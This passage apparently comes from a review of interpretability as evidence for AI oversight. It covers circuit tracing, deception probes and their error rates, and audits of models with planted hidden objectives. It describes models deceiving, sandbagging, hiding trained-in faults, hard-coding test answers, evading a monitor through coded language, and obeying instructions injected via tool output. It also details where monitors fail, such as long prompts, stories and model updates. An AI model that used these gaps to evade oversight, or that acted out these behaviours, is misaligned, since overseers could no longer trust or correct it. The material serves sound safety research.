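Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can also change how components rank. Suppose a model has three possible answers, with raw scores of 3 for Sacramento and 0 each for Austin and Houston. Patching component A raises Austin's score by 3 and Houston's by 6. Patching component B raises only Austin's score, by 2. A looks more important if *F* is the difference in raw score between Austin and Sacramento. But B looks more important if *F* is the probability of Austin, which B raises from about 5% to 26% and A leaves unchanged.

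These choices make a large difference. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for the circuits that GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters use for simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets, and also tried paraphrased prompts, different amounts of corruption and different ways of combining scores. Small changes often gave very different circuits.

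Part of the instability came from using faster methods that only approximate the patching score. But in GPT-2 small, even exact scores for the same connection varied widely between prompts of the same kind. An exact score for one pair of clean and corrupted prompts can therefore be a poor predictor of the score for another pair.

### Two accounts of one network

Two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism, a case that Lan and colleagues use to argue for auditing. Both teams studied small networks trained to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. A list of five items has 120 permutations. The network receives two permutations and has to return the one that has the same effect as applying them in sequence.

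*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same set-up but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial one-dimensional case. In this second account, the network sorts permutations into sets, such as all those that put a given item in a given position, and uses the sets to rule out answers. The paper argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted this account equally well.

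Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions on 128 networks. The networks normally set negative values in their hidden layer to zero. The account surprisingly implied that making those values positive instead would do no harm. When the researchers made this change, accuracy stayed perfect and the average error measure fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This evidence could reasonably have convinced a reviewer.

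However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network where they knew the sets account couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction. They concluded that these interventions could give strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it. They also found structure that both earlier teams had missed, and showed that each team had correctly described some properties of the neurons but hadn't fully explained how the neurons worked together.

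Wu and colleagues set a harder test for their own account by writing a program that used it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every pair of permutations. A good explanation lets the program check a small number of cases and infer the rest. Using their account, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. A program based on the sets account guaranteed 0% for every network. That is not strong evidence against the sets account, because the program might have set the minimum too low. But Wu and colleagues' own account also failed for about half the networks, and they claimed to understand only the other half.

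Getting from the first paper to the third took 20 months, even though the networks had a single hidden layer and researchers could test every possible input, neither of which is true of a frontier model.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More careful work may not always lead to a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could examine every possible circuit inside it.

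Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could have several valid interpretations. The researchers also started from two different sequences of logical steps and looked for each inside the network. They found perfect matches for both, in several places. In each match, changing a step in the logical sequence had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. A perfect intervention score therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, though these networks were very small and the result doesn't show how common the problem is in large ones.

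This resembles SHAP's problem of several valid answers. In Janzing and colleagues' example, though, researchers could not choose between the two sets of SHAP values by experiment. Competing circuits are claims about how the same network works, so an intervention can rule one out if the two predict different results. When both pass the available tests, researchers need a new test or stricter criteria for what counts as an explanation.

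Sometimes several explanations remain because the model computes the answer in several ways. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths on almost every prompt they studied. In that case, a developer can truthfully report that a circuit contributes to a behaviour, even though suppressing the circuit may not stop the behaviour.

If several explanations survive testing, the choice between them may not matter as long as they all make the same predictions. Every correct explanation of XOR gives the same outputs for its four possible inputs. But nobody can check every input to a frontier model. Suppose one explanation is that a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises the danger, and another is that it reacts to certain words. Both could predict the same response to every prompt in a test set, but different responses to a dangerous request that avoids those words. Testing one such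 request would tell an overseer more about which explanation is right than many interventions whose results both predict.

### Uses and tests in 2026

Official bodies quickly noticed attribution graphs, the output of circuit tracing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' paper for the Financial Stability Institute cited them as a glimpse into language models about six months after Anthropic published the method. SHAP, by comparison, was about eight years old when the international insurance supervisors recommended it. "Glimpse" is a fair description of what the graphs offer, and the Institute doesn't ask anyone to submit them.

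Outsiders can test the method on open models, because Anthropic has released tools for building the graphs. In the most useful recent test, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's own neurons, which removes the need for a transcoder and for error nodes. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly on a set of verb-agreement tasks. They also repeated the Dallas study on the chat version of that model and got similar results. This makes the two-step account more believable, because they used a different company's model and different units.

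The same study shows that circuit size depends heavily on the choice of units. When Arora and colleagues measured neurons at one point in the MLP instead of a slightly later one, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. If a developer reports that a behaviour depends on a small circuit, the circuit's size therefore partly reflects the method. The study is limited evidence about graphs of current frontier models, because the researchers still froze attention when computing the contributions and used a model with only eight billion parameters.

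Other researchers are extending the method to new kinds of model and new purposes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process images as well as text, with human experts deriving the final circuit from the graph. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected words in a model's written reasoning to detect reasoning that doesn't match the computation behind it. Turning graphs into a detector makes them easier to evaluate, because researchers can measure its error rate on cases where they know the answer, which they can't do for a single graph with a plausible story.

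### What one traced prompt can show

The case closest to frontier oversight is Anthropic's auditing game, in which a model had the hidden objective of exploiting the biases of automated graders. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective, so they were explaining it rather than discovering it. They found a feature for the graders' biases that was active on all 100 short prompts when these were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that formatting.

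They then traced three examples. One supposed bias was a liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the model's probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This is evidence that the features influenced the model's behaviour on that prompt. The check on 100 prompts supports the broader claim that the model represents the biases whenever it acts as an assistant.

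In the graph for another bias, however, most of the influence came from paths that bypassed the bias features. The model had been asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup and answered "Chocolate". Training had apparently also given it a direct habit of recommending chocolate. An overseer who had seen only the poem graph would have misunderstood how the model came to recommend chocolate, even though both behaviours came from the same training.

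Tracing a single prompt can show that the model used a particular mechanism in that case, if interventions change the model's answer as predicted. It can't show how often the model uses that mechanism or whether it has others. To support claims about the model's general behaviour, a developer would have to trace a random sample of prompts and report the failures along with the successes.

Even a random sample would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose a developer traces 100 random prompts, gets a readable graph for 25, and finds no sign of a hidden objective in any of them. If the objective affected one prompt in 100 and a readable graph always revealed it, the developer would still have a 78% chance of finding nothing in 25 graphs. The other 75 prompts would remain unexplained, and they would probably include more than their share of the unusual prompts, which an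 overseer has most reason to check.

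## Probes as evidence

Circuit tracing produces a detailed account of how a model processes one prompt, but it is hard to know how often such accounts are wrong. A probe produces only a score, but a researcher can run it on thousands of labelled responses and count its mistakes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. Developers now use probes to monitor for misuse, and some researchers hope to use them to detect deception.

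### From labelled examples to an alarm

Building a deception probe starts with examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy way to get them, taken from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The researcher presents a simple statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, to the model twice as the model's own answer. Before one copy, the researcher instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person, and before the other, a deceptive one.

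The answer has the same words both times, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues also leave out the last five tokens of each answer, so that the probe can't learn from whether the finished statement is true. The researcher records the activations at one layer and fits a formula that gives each response a score, *s*:

$$s=b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot h_j$$

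Here *hⱼ* is the list of activations at token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens, and *w* holds one weight for each activation. *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the response lies along it. Fitting sets *w* and the constant *b* so that deceptive examples tend to score high and honest ones low. Somebody also has to choose a threshold and flag every response whose score reaches it.

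### Good rankings and bad alarms

Researchers usually summarise a probe with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(S^{+}>S^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+}=S^{-})$$

Suppose two deceptive responses score 9 and 6, and three honest ones score 7, 3 and 1. The deceptive response scores higher in five of the six deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

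An alarm uses a single threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. With a threshold of 5, the probe in this example catches both deceptive responses but also flags one of the three honest ones. With a threshold of 8, it flags no honest responses but misses one of the deceptive ones. An overseer therefore needs the catch rate (the share of positive examples the probe flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of negative examples it flags) at the alarm's threshold.

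A monitor's detection rate at a given threshold can be much worse than its AUROC suggests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor for high-stakes requests that combined activations with features of the visible text. Its AUROC was 0.957, above the 0.95 minimum that Seth and Sankarapu proposed for certification. But at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught only 64% of the high-stakes requests.

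Another of Gao's monitors used an AI agent's activations to predict whether the agent would obey a malicious instruction it had just found hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases and treats the result as under-supported. However, a monitor that caught 10% of such cases on average would miss all 38 only about 2% of the time.

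False alarms also add up when a monitor checks an agent repeatedly during one task. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, ten checks will produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless tasks.

### Information the model may not use

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses, or appear to find information when it has only memorised its examples. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained probes to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 ordinary ones, using activations with about 4,096 numbers each. With so many numbers and so few prompts, a linear probe can separate almost any two groups. The study therefore also trained probes on harmless pairs of topics, such as food and technology. If those probes do as well as the political one, its accuracy is not evidence of anything specific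 to politics.

Barez and colleagues describe a more general check called a control task, in which the researcher gives the examples random labels and retrains the probe. The drop in accuracy is the probe's selectivity. If a probe is 95% accurate with the real labels and 60% accurate with random ones, much of its success comes from the activations. If it still reaches 93% with random labels, the probe is flexible enough to fit nearly anything, and the original 95% is little evidence about what the activations contain.

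Neither check shows that the model uses the information. For that, the researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

After this change, the probe gives every response the same score. If the model stops deceiving, the information along that direction probably contributed to the deception. If the model still deceives, it may not have been using the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. The opposite test copies the component along *w* from a deceptive run into an honest one. If the model then starts to deceive, that is good evidence that it uses the information.

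A monitor doesn't need to pass these tests to be useful. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers built a probe for a model with a planted trigger that switched it to harmful behaviour. They used the difference between the model's activations after it answered "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it included neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

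Barez and colleagues nevertheless consider it inappropriate to use probes to evaluate a model's safety, or to conclude that a property is absent because a probe for it has poor accuracy. A probe that tracks something that merely accompanies deception may work well until the two stop occurring together.

### The strategic deception results

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on deception that was more realistic than its training examples. In one test, a simulated trading agent could hide its use of inside information, and in another, a model could deliberately do badly on a safety evaluation. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

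These are some of the best error rates available for any interpretability method, but deception is presumably rare, so most alarms could still be false. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones would flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
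| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. That may be acceptable for a monitor, since reading 1,094 responses is much easier than reading 100,000. But a single alarm would be a poor basis for accusing the model of deception.

An overseer can't learn much about the model as a whole from the number of alarms either. A model that never deceived would still produce about 1,000 alarms. If the false-positive rate were really 1.1%, the same model would produce 1,100, more than the deceptive model in the table. Somebody has to read the flagged responses and decide which are deceptive.

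Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test such a detector properly. Chughtai also co-wrote the probe study, so this is partly a judgement on his own results. All three think a detector with any signal at all could help reduce risk.

### Other kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. On a dataset about deliberate underperformance it scored 0.518, hardly better than guessing. On one in which models lie about facts under pressure, it scored 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

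When the researchers trained a new probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the information needed to detect deception was present. A probe can therefore be nearly perfect on the kind of deception it was trained on and useless on another kind.

The best remedy they found was to change the pair of instructions used in training, for example to contrast honesty with concealment or with a white lie. Using the best pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but they chose the pairs after seeing the results. In a separate test on artificial examples, where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. They advise deciding which kind of deception matters and building a probe for it. That is sensible for a developer worried about a chatbot flattering customers,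 but harder to do for a hidden objective, because nobody knows what form the deception would take.

The original probe also raised false alarms on fiction and on some honest answers. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a simpler error, in which a probe for high-stakes conversations flagged a remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit.

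*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) measured how well a probe trained only on role-played deception detects other kinds, using a model with eight billion parameters. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading test and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction.

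The researchers then had a language model describe the main directions of variation in the role-play data and pick the ones most likely to apply elsewhere. Restricting the probe to those directions raised one result from 0.706 to 0.881, but the other only from 0.606 to 0.662.

A probe's perfect score on new data can mislead if that data is too similar to the training data. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

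### Probes already in service

The most advanced use of probes is detecting misuse by users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card says two of its models run with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company added such classifiers partly to detect cyber abuse. Google uses probes in Gemini, and Anthropic uses one to screen Claude Fable 5.1's traffic.

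Much of the appeal of probes is that they need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations they use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. The study set its classifiers to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. In the earlier example, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real.

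In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) published unusually detailed error rates for probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they chose each probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on an everyday prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate question about cybersecurity.

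| Detector | False alarms on everyday coding prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token, so a short malicious request barely changes the score of a prompt that also contains several software projects. The improved probe uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens instead. It needed no long prompts in training, but finding the problem required testing on them. Results for short attacks alone would have given no reason to expect the linear probe to miss 99% of attacks in long prompts.

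A monitor can also fail when the developer updates the model, even if the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of probes that detect harmful prompts so that they flagged 1% of harmless ones, then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 tests. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the prompts, so if an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same while many more harmless prompts can cross the threshold.

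In the example with 100,000 responses, a false-positive rate of 15.12% would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 999. Once somebody notices the increase, the developer can easily correct it by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them.

Training can also teach a model to evade probes, so error rates from before such training may be far too optimistic.

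### What would count as deceiving on purpose?

A security expert can read a prompt and say whether it asks for help with an attack, so Kramár and colleagues could label their data and count the misses. A label for deception, however, depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They contrast it with simpler kinds of deception, such as a stick insect misleading predators by its shape or an opossum playing dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player expects an opponent to conclude.

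One of their examples is a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of criticising some nationalities. The summaries would look the same either way, so a researcher can't use them to tell whether a deception probe should raise an alarm.

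To make a convincing case of strategic deception, researchers would need evidence that the model believed one thing, led someone to believe another, and did so because of the effect on that person. They can test the last part by changing the information the model has about its audience. If the model stops lying once the lie could no longer work, the lying is less likely to be a reflex. The game results that Claude Mythos 5.1 invented are far from sufficient evidence of strategic deception, because the model may have been trying to mislead the user or may only have learned to write plausible summaries.

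Most tests use instructed or role-played deception because it is easy to produce. The insider-trading test in the probe study, for example, casts the model as a trading bot. A model that lies in character may not intend to fool the real user, just as a novelist doesn't intend to fool readers. In another common test, the model guards a secret facility and has to tell the US president whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its "ramrod straight" posture. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked the same model who would write prompts like those in that benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

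This makes the error rates hard to interpret. The benchmark counts a miss when a probe doesn't flag the guard's lie, but that may be the correct result if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. A probe that does flag the lie may be detecting fiction rather than an attempt to deceive.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it usually kept to that identity even after they asked it to stop role-playing. They think Gemini had probably come to believe this, in which case it would be wrong to label its answers as lies.

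Labeling deception from a model's written reasoning avoids some of this trouble, because a written plan to deceive is strong evidence of intent. But any deception the model didn't write down is then labeled "honest". A probe could also score well by reacting to words about deceiving, which a text monitor could find without the activations. Planting a false belief through training doesn't help much, since the researcher still has to show that the model holds the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda are more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

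If researchers confirm a few cases, they may be able to train a probe on them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that for spam and dishonesty, a probe trained on ten or fewer positive examples generally did better with many negative examples than with an equal number. Measuring a probe's catch rate takes more cases than training it does. A probe that caught ten out of ten new cases could still have a true catch rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

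Probes come closest to having measurable error rates because, unlike SAE labels and circuit graphs, they give a numerical answer to a question the researcher fixed beforehand. The false-positive rate is easier to keep up to date than the false-negative rate. If nearly all of a model's ordinary responses are honest, the share that a deception probe flags is close to its false-positive rate, and the developer can measure that share every day.

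Overseers can't measure the catch rate on ordinary traffic, because nobody knows which unflagged responses were deceptive. They have to use known cases, which so far are mostly models following instructions or playing a part. In the example with 100 deceptive responses in 100,000, if the probe catches 95% of them, an unflagged response has a 0.005% chance of being deceptive. If the probe catches just 30% of the deception that a model carries out for its own ends, that chance is 0.07%, barely below the 0.1% chance before using the probe.

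## Safeguards the precedent supports

To count the hidden objectives that a method misses, researchers have to test it on models where they planted the objectives themselves, because nobody knows which real models have them. Lenders used SHAP for years without an agreed test of this kind. Frontier developers could avoid that delay, because such tests now exist.

### Models with planted faults

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted faults. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The models often admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker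 method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, acted as the investigator. In each run, it questioned a model with a hidden behaviour, made ten guesses about what the behaviour was, and succeeded if any guess was right. It did 16 runs for each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. With that tool, a second AI wrote many varied passages and the investigator read the model's continuations as plain text, without looking inside the model.

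SAEs and the logit lens, which shows the words a middle layer seems to favour, gave little benefit on any type of model. Changing the activations to make the model more honest lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%, apparently because models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed the false leads.

A developer could still pick a flattering example from these results. On one model that argues against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, but in 15 with either of two tools that don't look inside the model. The five tools Sheshadri and colleagues tested that do use a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.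 Nobody knows which type best resembles a future frontier model, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many types.

These rates also depend on the investigator. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. SAEs revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features.

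The benchmark measures detection but not false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator always makes ten guesses. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) shows how to measure false alarms. It trains models to be secretly loyal to a particular party, then runs the same audit on the three original models. Any loyalty the auditor reports in those three is a false alarm.

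In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) paired each of five faulty models with a matched control that lacked the fault. They tried ten standard methods of eliciting the hidden behaviour, and each appeared to elicit it about as often in the controls as in the faulty models. Without the controls, an auditor could have mistaken those responses for evidence of the fault.

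Kane and colleagues' own method did separate the pairs. They retrained a small part of each model on blatant examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model which already has the behaviour will pick it up faster. The auditor has to guess the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. They have not compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

They also tested the method on a smaller set of AuditBench models that Sheshadri and colleagues had built from a different base model. Before starting, they set a standard for how clearly a model had to show its documented behaviour. Only 7 of the 13 models they screened met it. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, that may be because the model shows little of the behaviour rather than because the audit was poor.

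Even a well-made planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that a given quirk appeared about equally often, but the success of four interpretability tools still varied greatly with the method. The tools often did worse when the quirk was mixed into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. The tools generally did much worse on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model.

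Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe how clumsy training may cause the opposite error, by damaging a test model and making a tool look worse than it is. They re-examined 19 models from the same suite and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept their general abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and scores on a knowledge test. A detection rate from planted faults could therefore be too high or too low, so developers should report it separately for each planting method.

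### Baselines and positive controls

Baselines take much less work than building 56 models. The tests of SAEs used two kinds, simple probes and random networks, and both showed that a good score can mean less than it seems. Yoo's experiment used a third kind by giving the auditor evidence from the wrong case, which the auditor cited almost as often as the right evidence. A developer could run the same check on its own review board by slipping in a few readouts from a different model and seeing whether anyone objects.

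Barez and colleagues build random baselines into the way they measure whether a circuit matters. They disable the circuit and calculate how much of the behaviour the model loses:

$$\text{Necessity}=1-\frac{\text{performance with the circuit disabled}}{\text{normal performance}}$$

Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, but 30% once researchers disable its supposed refusal circuit. The necessity score is 0.67. But if disabling random parts of the same size cuts refusals to 60%, those parts score 0.33, so about half of the circuit's apparent effect may come from general damage to the model.

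Necessity belongs to one of five dimensions on which they want researchers to judge every method:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Share of prompts on which disabling them has a meaningful effect |
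| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random seed, setting or paraphrase? | Agreement between repeated runs |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | The necessity score |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model with it than without it |

A method can do better on stability than on faithfulness, as SHAP did on one of Uddin and Aziz's fraud models. Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to define success before they start and to report results on all five dimensions, along with any failures. They admit that the thresholds may be arbitrary and that the full set of tests could require too many resources for large studies.

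The larger limitation for an overseer is that the framework starts from a known behaviour and prompts that bring it out. If a model has a hidden objective, the overseer has neither. High marks on all five dimensions could show that a method explains refusals well, but not how often it would overlook a hidden objective.

A clean result can also come from a tool that isn't working. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which audits a property of how models process text in order, nearly published three false clean verdicts because the models had loaded in a broken state and would have shown no signal whether or not there was a fault. It now accepts a clean verdict only if the audit also catches faults deliberately injected into the same loaded copy of the model.

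A developer could do the same for a deception probe by running a stored set of deceptive examples through the exact version of the model it plans to release. This test would take almost no effort and would show that the probe works on that version, but not that it can catch kinds of deception missing from the stored set.

### What a clean audit is worth

Once researchers have estimated a detection rate, an overseer can calculate how reassuring a clean audit should be. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit and *d* the share of hidden objectives the method detects. If the method never raises a false alarm, then

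$$P(\text{hidden objective}\mid\text{clean audit})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

The top of the fraction is the chance that the model has a hidden objective and the audit misses it. The bottom adds the chance that the model has none. With a starting probability of 10%, the results are:

| Share of hidden objectives the method detects | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|
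| 10% | 9.1% |
| 35.5% (AuditBench, chat alone) | 6.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 58% (AuditBench, best tool) | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The AuditBench rates are only illustrative because they come from faults planted in an older open model. But even at the best rate, nearly half of the original suspicion remains.

An average detection rate can also differ from the rate for the particular fault an overseer is worried about. Using chat alone, the AuditBench investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. At those rates, if an overseer initially thought each fault was 10% likely, an audit that didn't find it would lower that probability to 0.7% for the first fault but only to 7.5% for the second.

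Uncertainty about whether a detection rate applies to real faults also matters. Suppose a method detects 90% of planted objectives, but the overseer thinks its rate for natural ones is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. After a clean audit, the probability that the model has such an objective is 5.3%, the same as if the method were known to detect half of them.

A second audit helps only if it can detect hidden objectives that the first one missed. If two independent audits each detect half of all hidden objectives and neither finds one, the probability that the model has a hidden objective would fall to 2.7%. If both audits miss the same objectives, it would stay at 5.3%, the level after the first audit.

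Demonstrating a high detection rate also takes many planted faults. To be 95% confident that a method catches at least 90% of faults, researchers need to test it on 29 different ones with no misses. To show that it catches at least 99%, they need 299. AuditBench has 14 different behaviours, so even if these were a random sample of the faults that matter, a method that found all of them could have a true detection rate as low as 81% at the same confidence level.

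Overseers should therefore give a clean result no more credit than a measured detection rate justifies, and none if nobody has measured one. They can act on alarms much earlier, once they know roughly how often the tool raises false ones. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, reach a similar rule for audits that reword benchmark questions to check whether a model scored well only because it had seen the originals in training. Their audit missed a substantial share of the effect they had planted, and they conclude that nobody should quote a clean result as proof that a model hasn't seen the questions.

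Tying credit to the measured detection rate would also give developers a reason to run tools whose alarms could count against them and to pay for tests with planted faults. An overseer could go further and require developers to run the tool and publish the result.

### A result that would count as failure

The easiest remedy for checkbox explanations is for the developer to write down three things before running the method: the claim, the result that would count against it, and a commitment to publish either way. Kane and colleagues similarly fixed their screening standard in advance, which makes it harder to suspect them of choosing their seven models to suit the method. *The Mask Is Not the Model* lists every model it tried and failed to audit, so readers can see what is missing.

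The pilot proposed by Seth and Sankarapu is the most detailed plan for doing this with frontier models. The developer first makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where X might be refusing to help make bioweapons. The verifier must be able to check X on examples that the verifier controls. Along with ordinary refusal statistics, the developer supplies three lines of internal evidence, each with a minimum result, or floor:

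| Line of evidence | What it should show | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations predict whether a prompt calls for the behaviour | AUROC of at least 0.95 |
| Activation patching | Disabling certain components makes the model refuse much less often | An effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| Comparison before and after safety training | The probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training | Any positive difference |

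The verifier repeats all three inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights and training data private. The computing budget is fixed in advance, for example at one day on a single H100 chip, so that the verifier can't keep searching until something fails. The verifier publishes the verdict, whatever it is.

This plan is far better than a checkbox because a developer can fail it. Seth and Sankarapu also name results that would change their minds, including a finding within two or three years that pilots like this distinguish aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones no better than good behavioural tests do.

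The floor for the probe is the weakest part. It is based on what one team's deception probes achieved on that team's own test sets, not on how many errors would be tolerable for bioweapons requests. The wording is also confusing, because the floor applies to scenarios in which a model conceals something, while the probe in the example predicts when a prompt calls for a refusal. Gao's monitor for high-stakes requests would meet this floor, even though it missed over a third of those requests at a 5% false-alarm rate.

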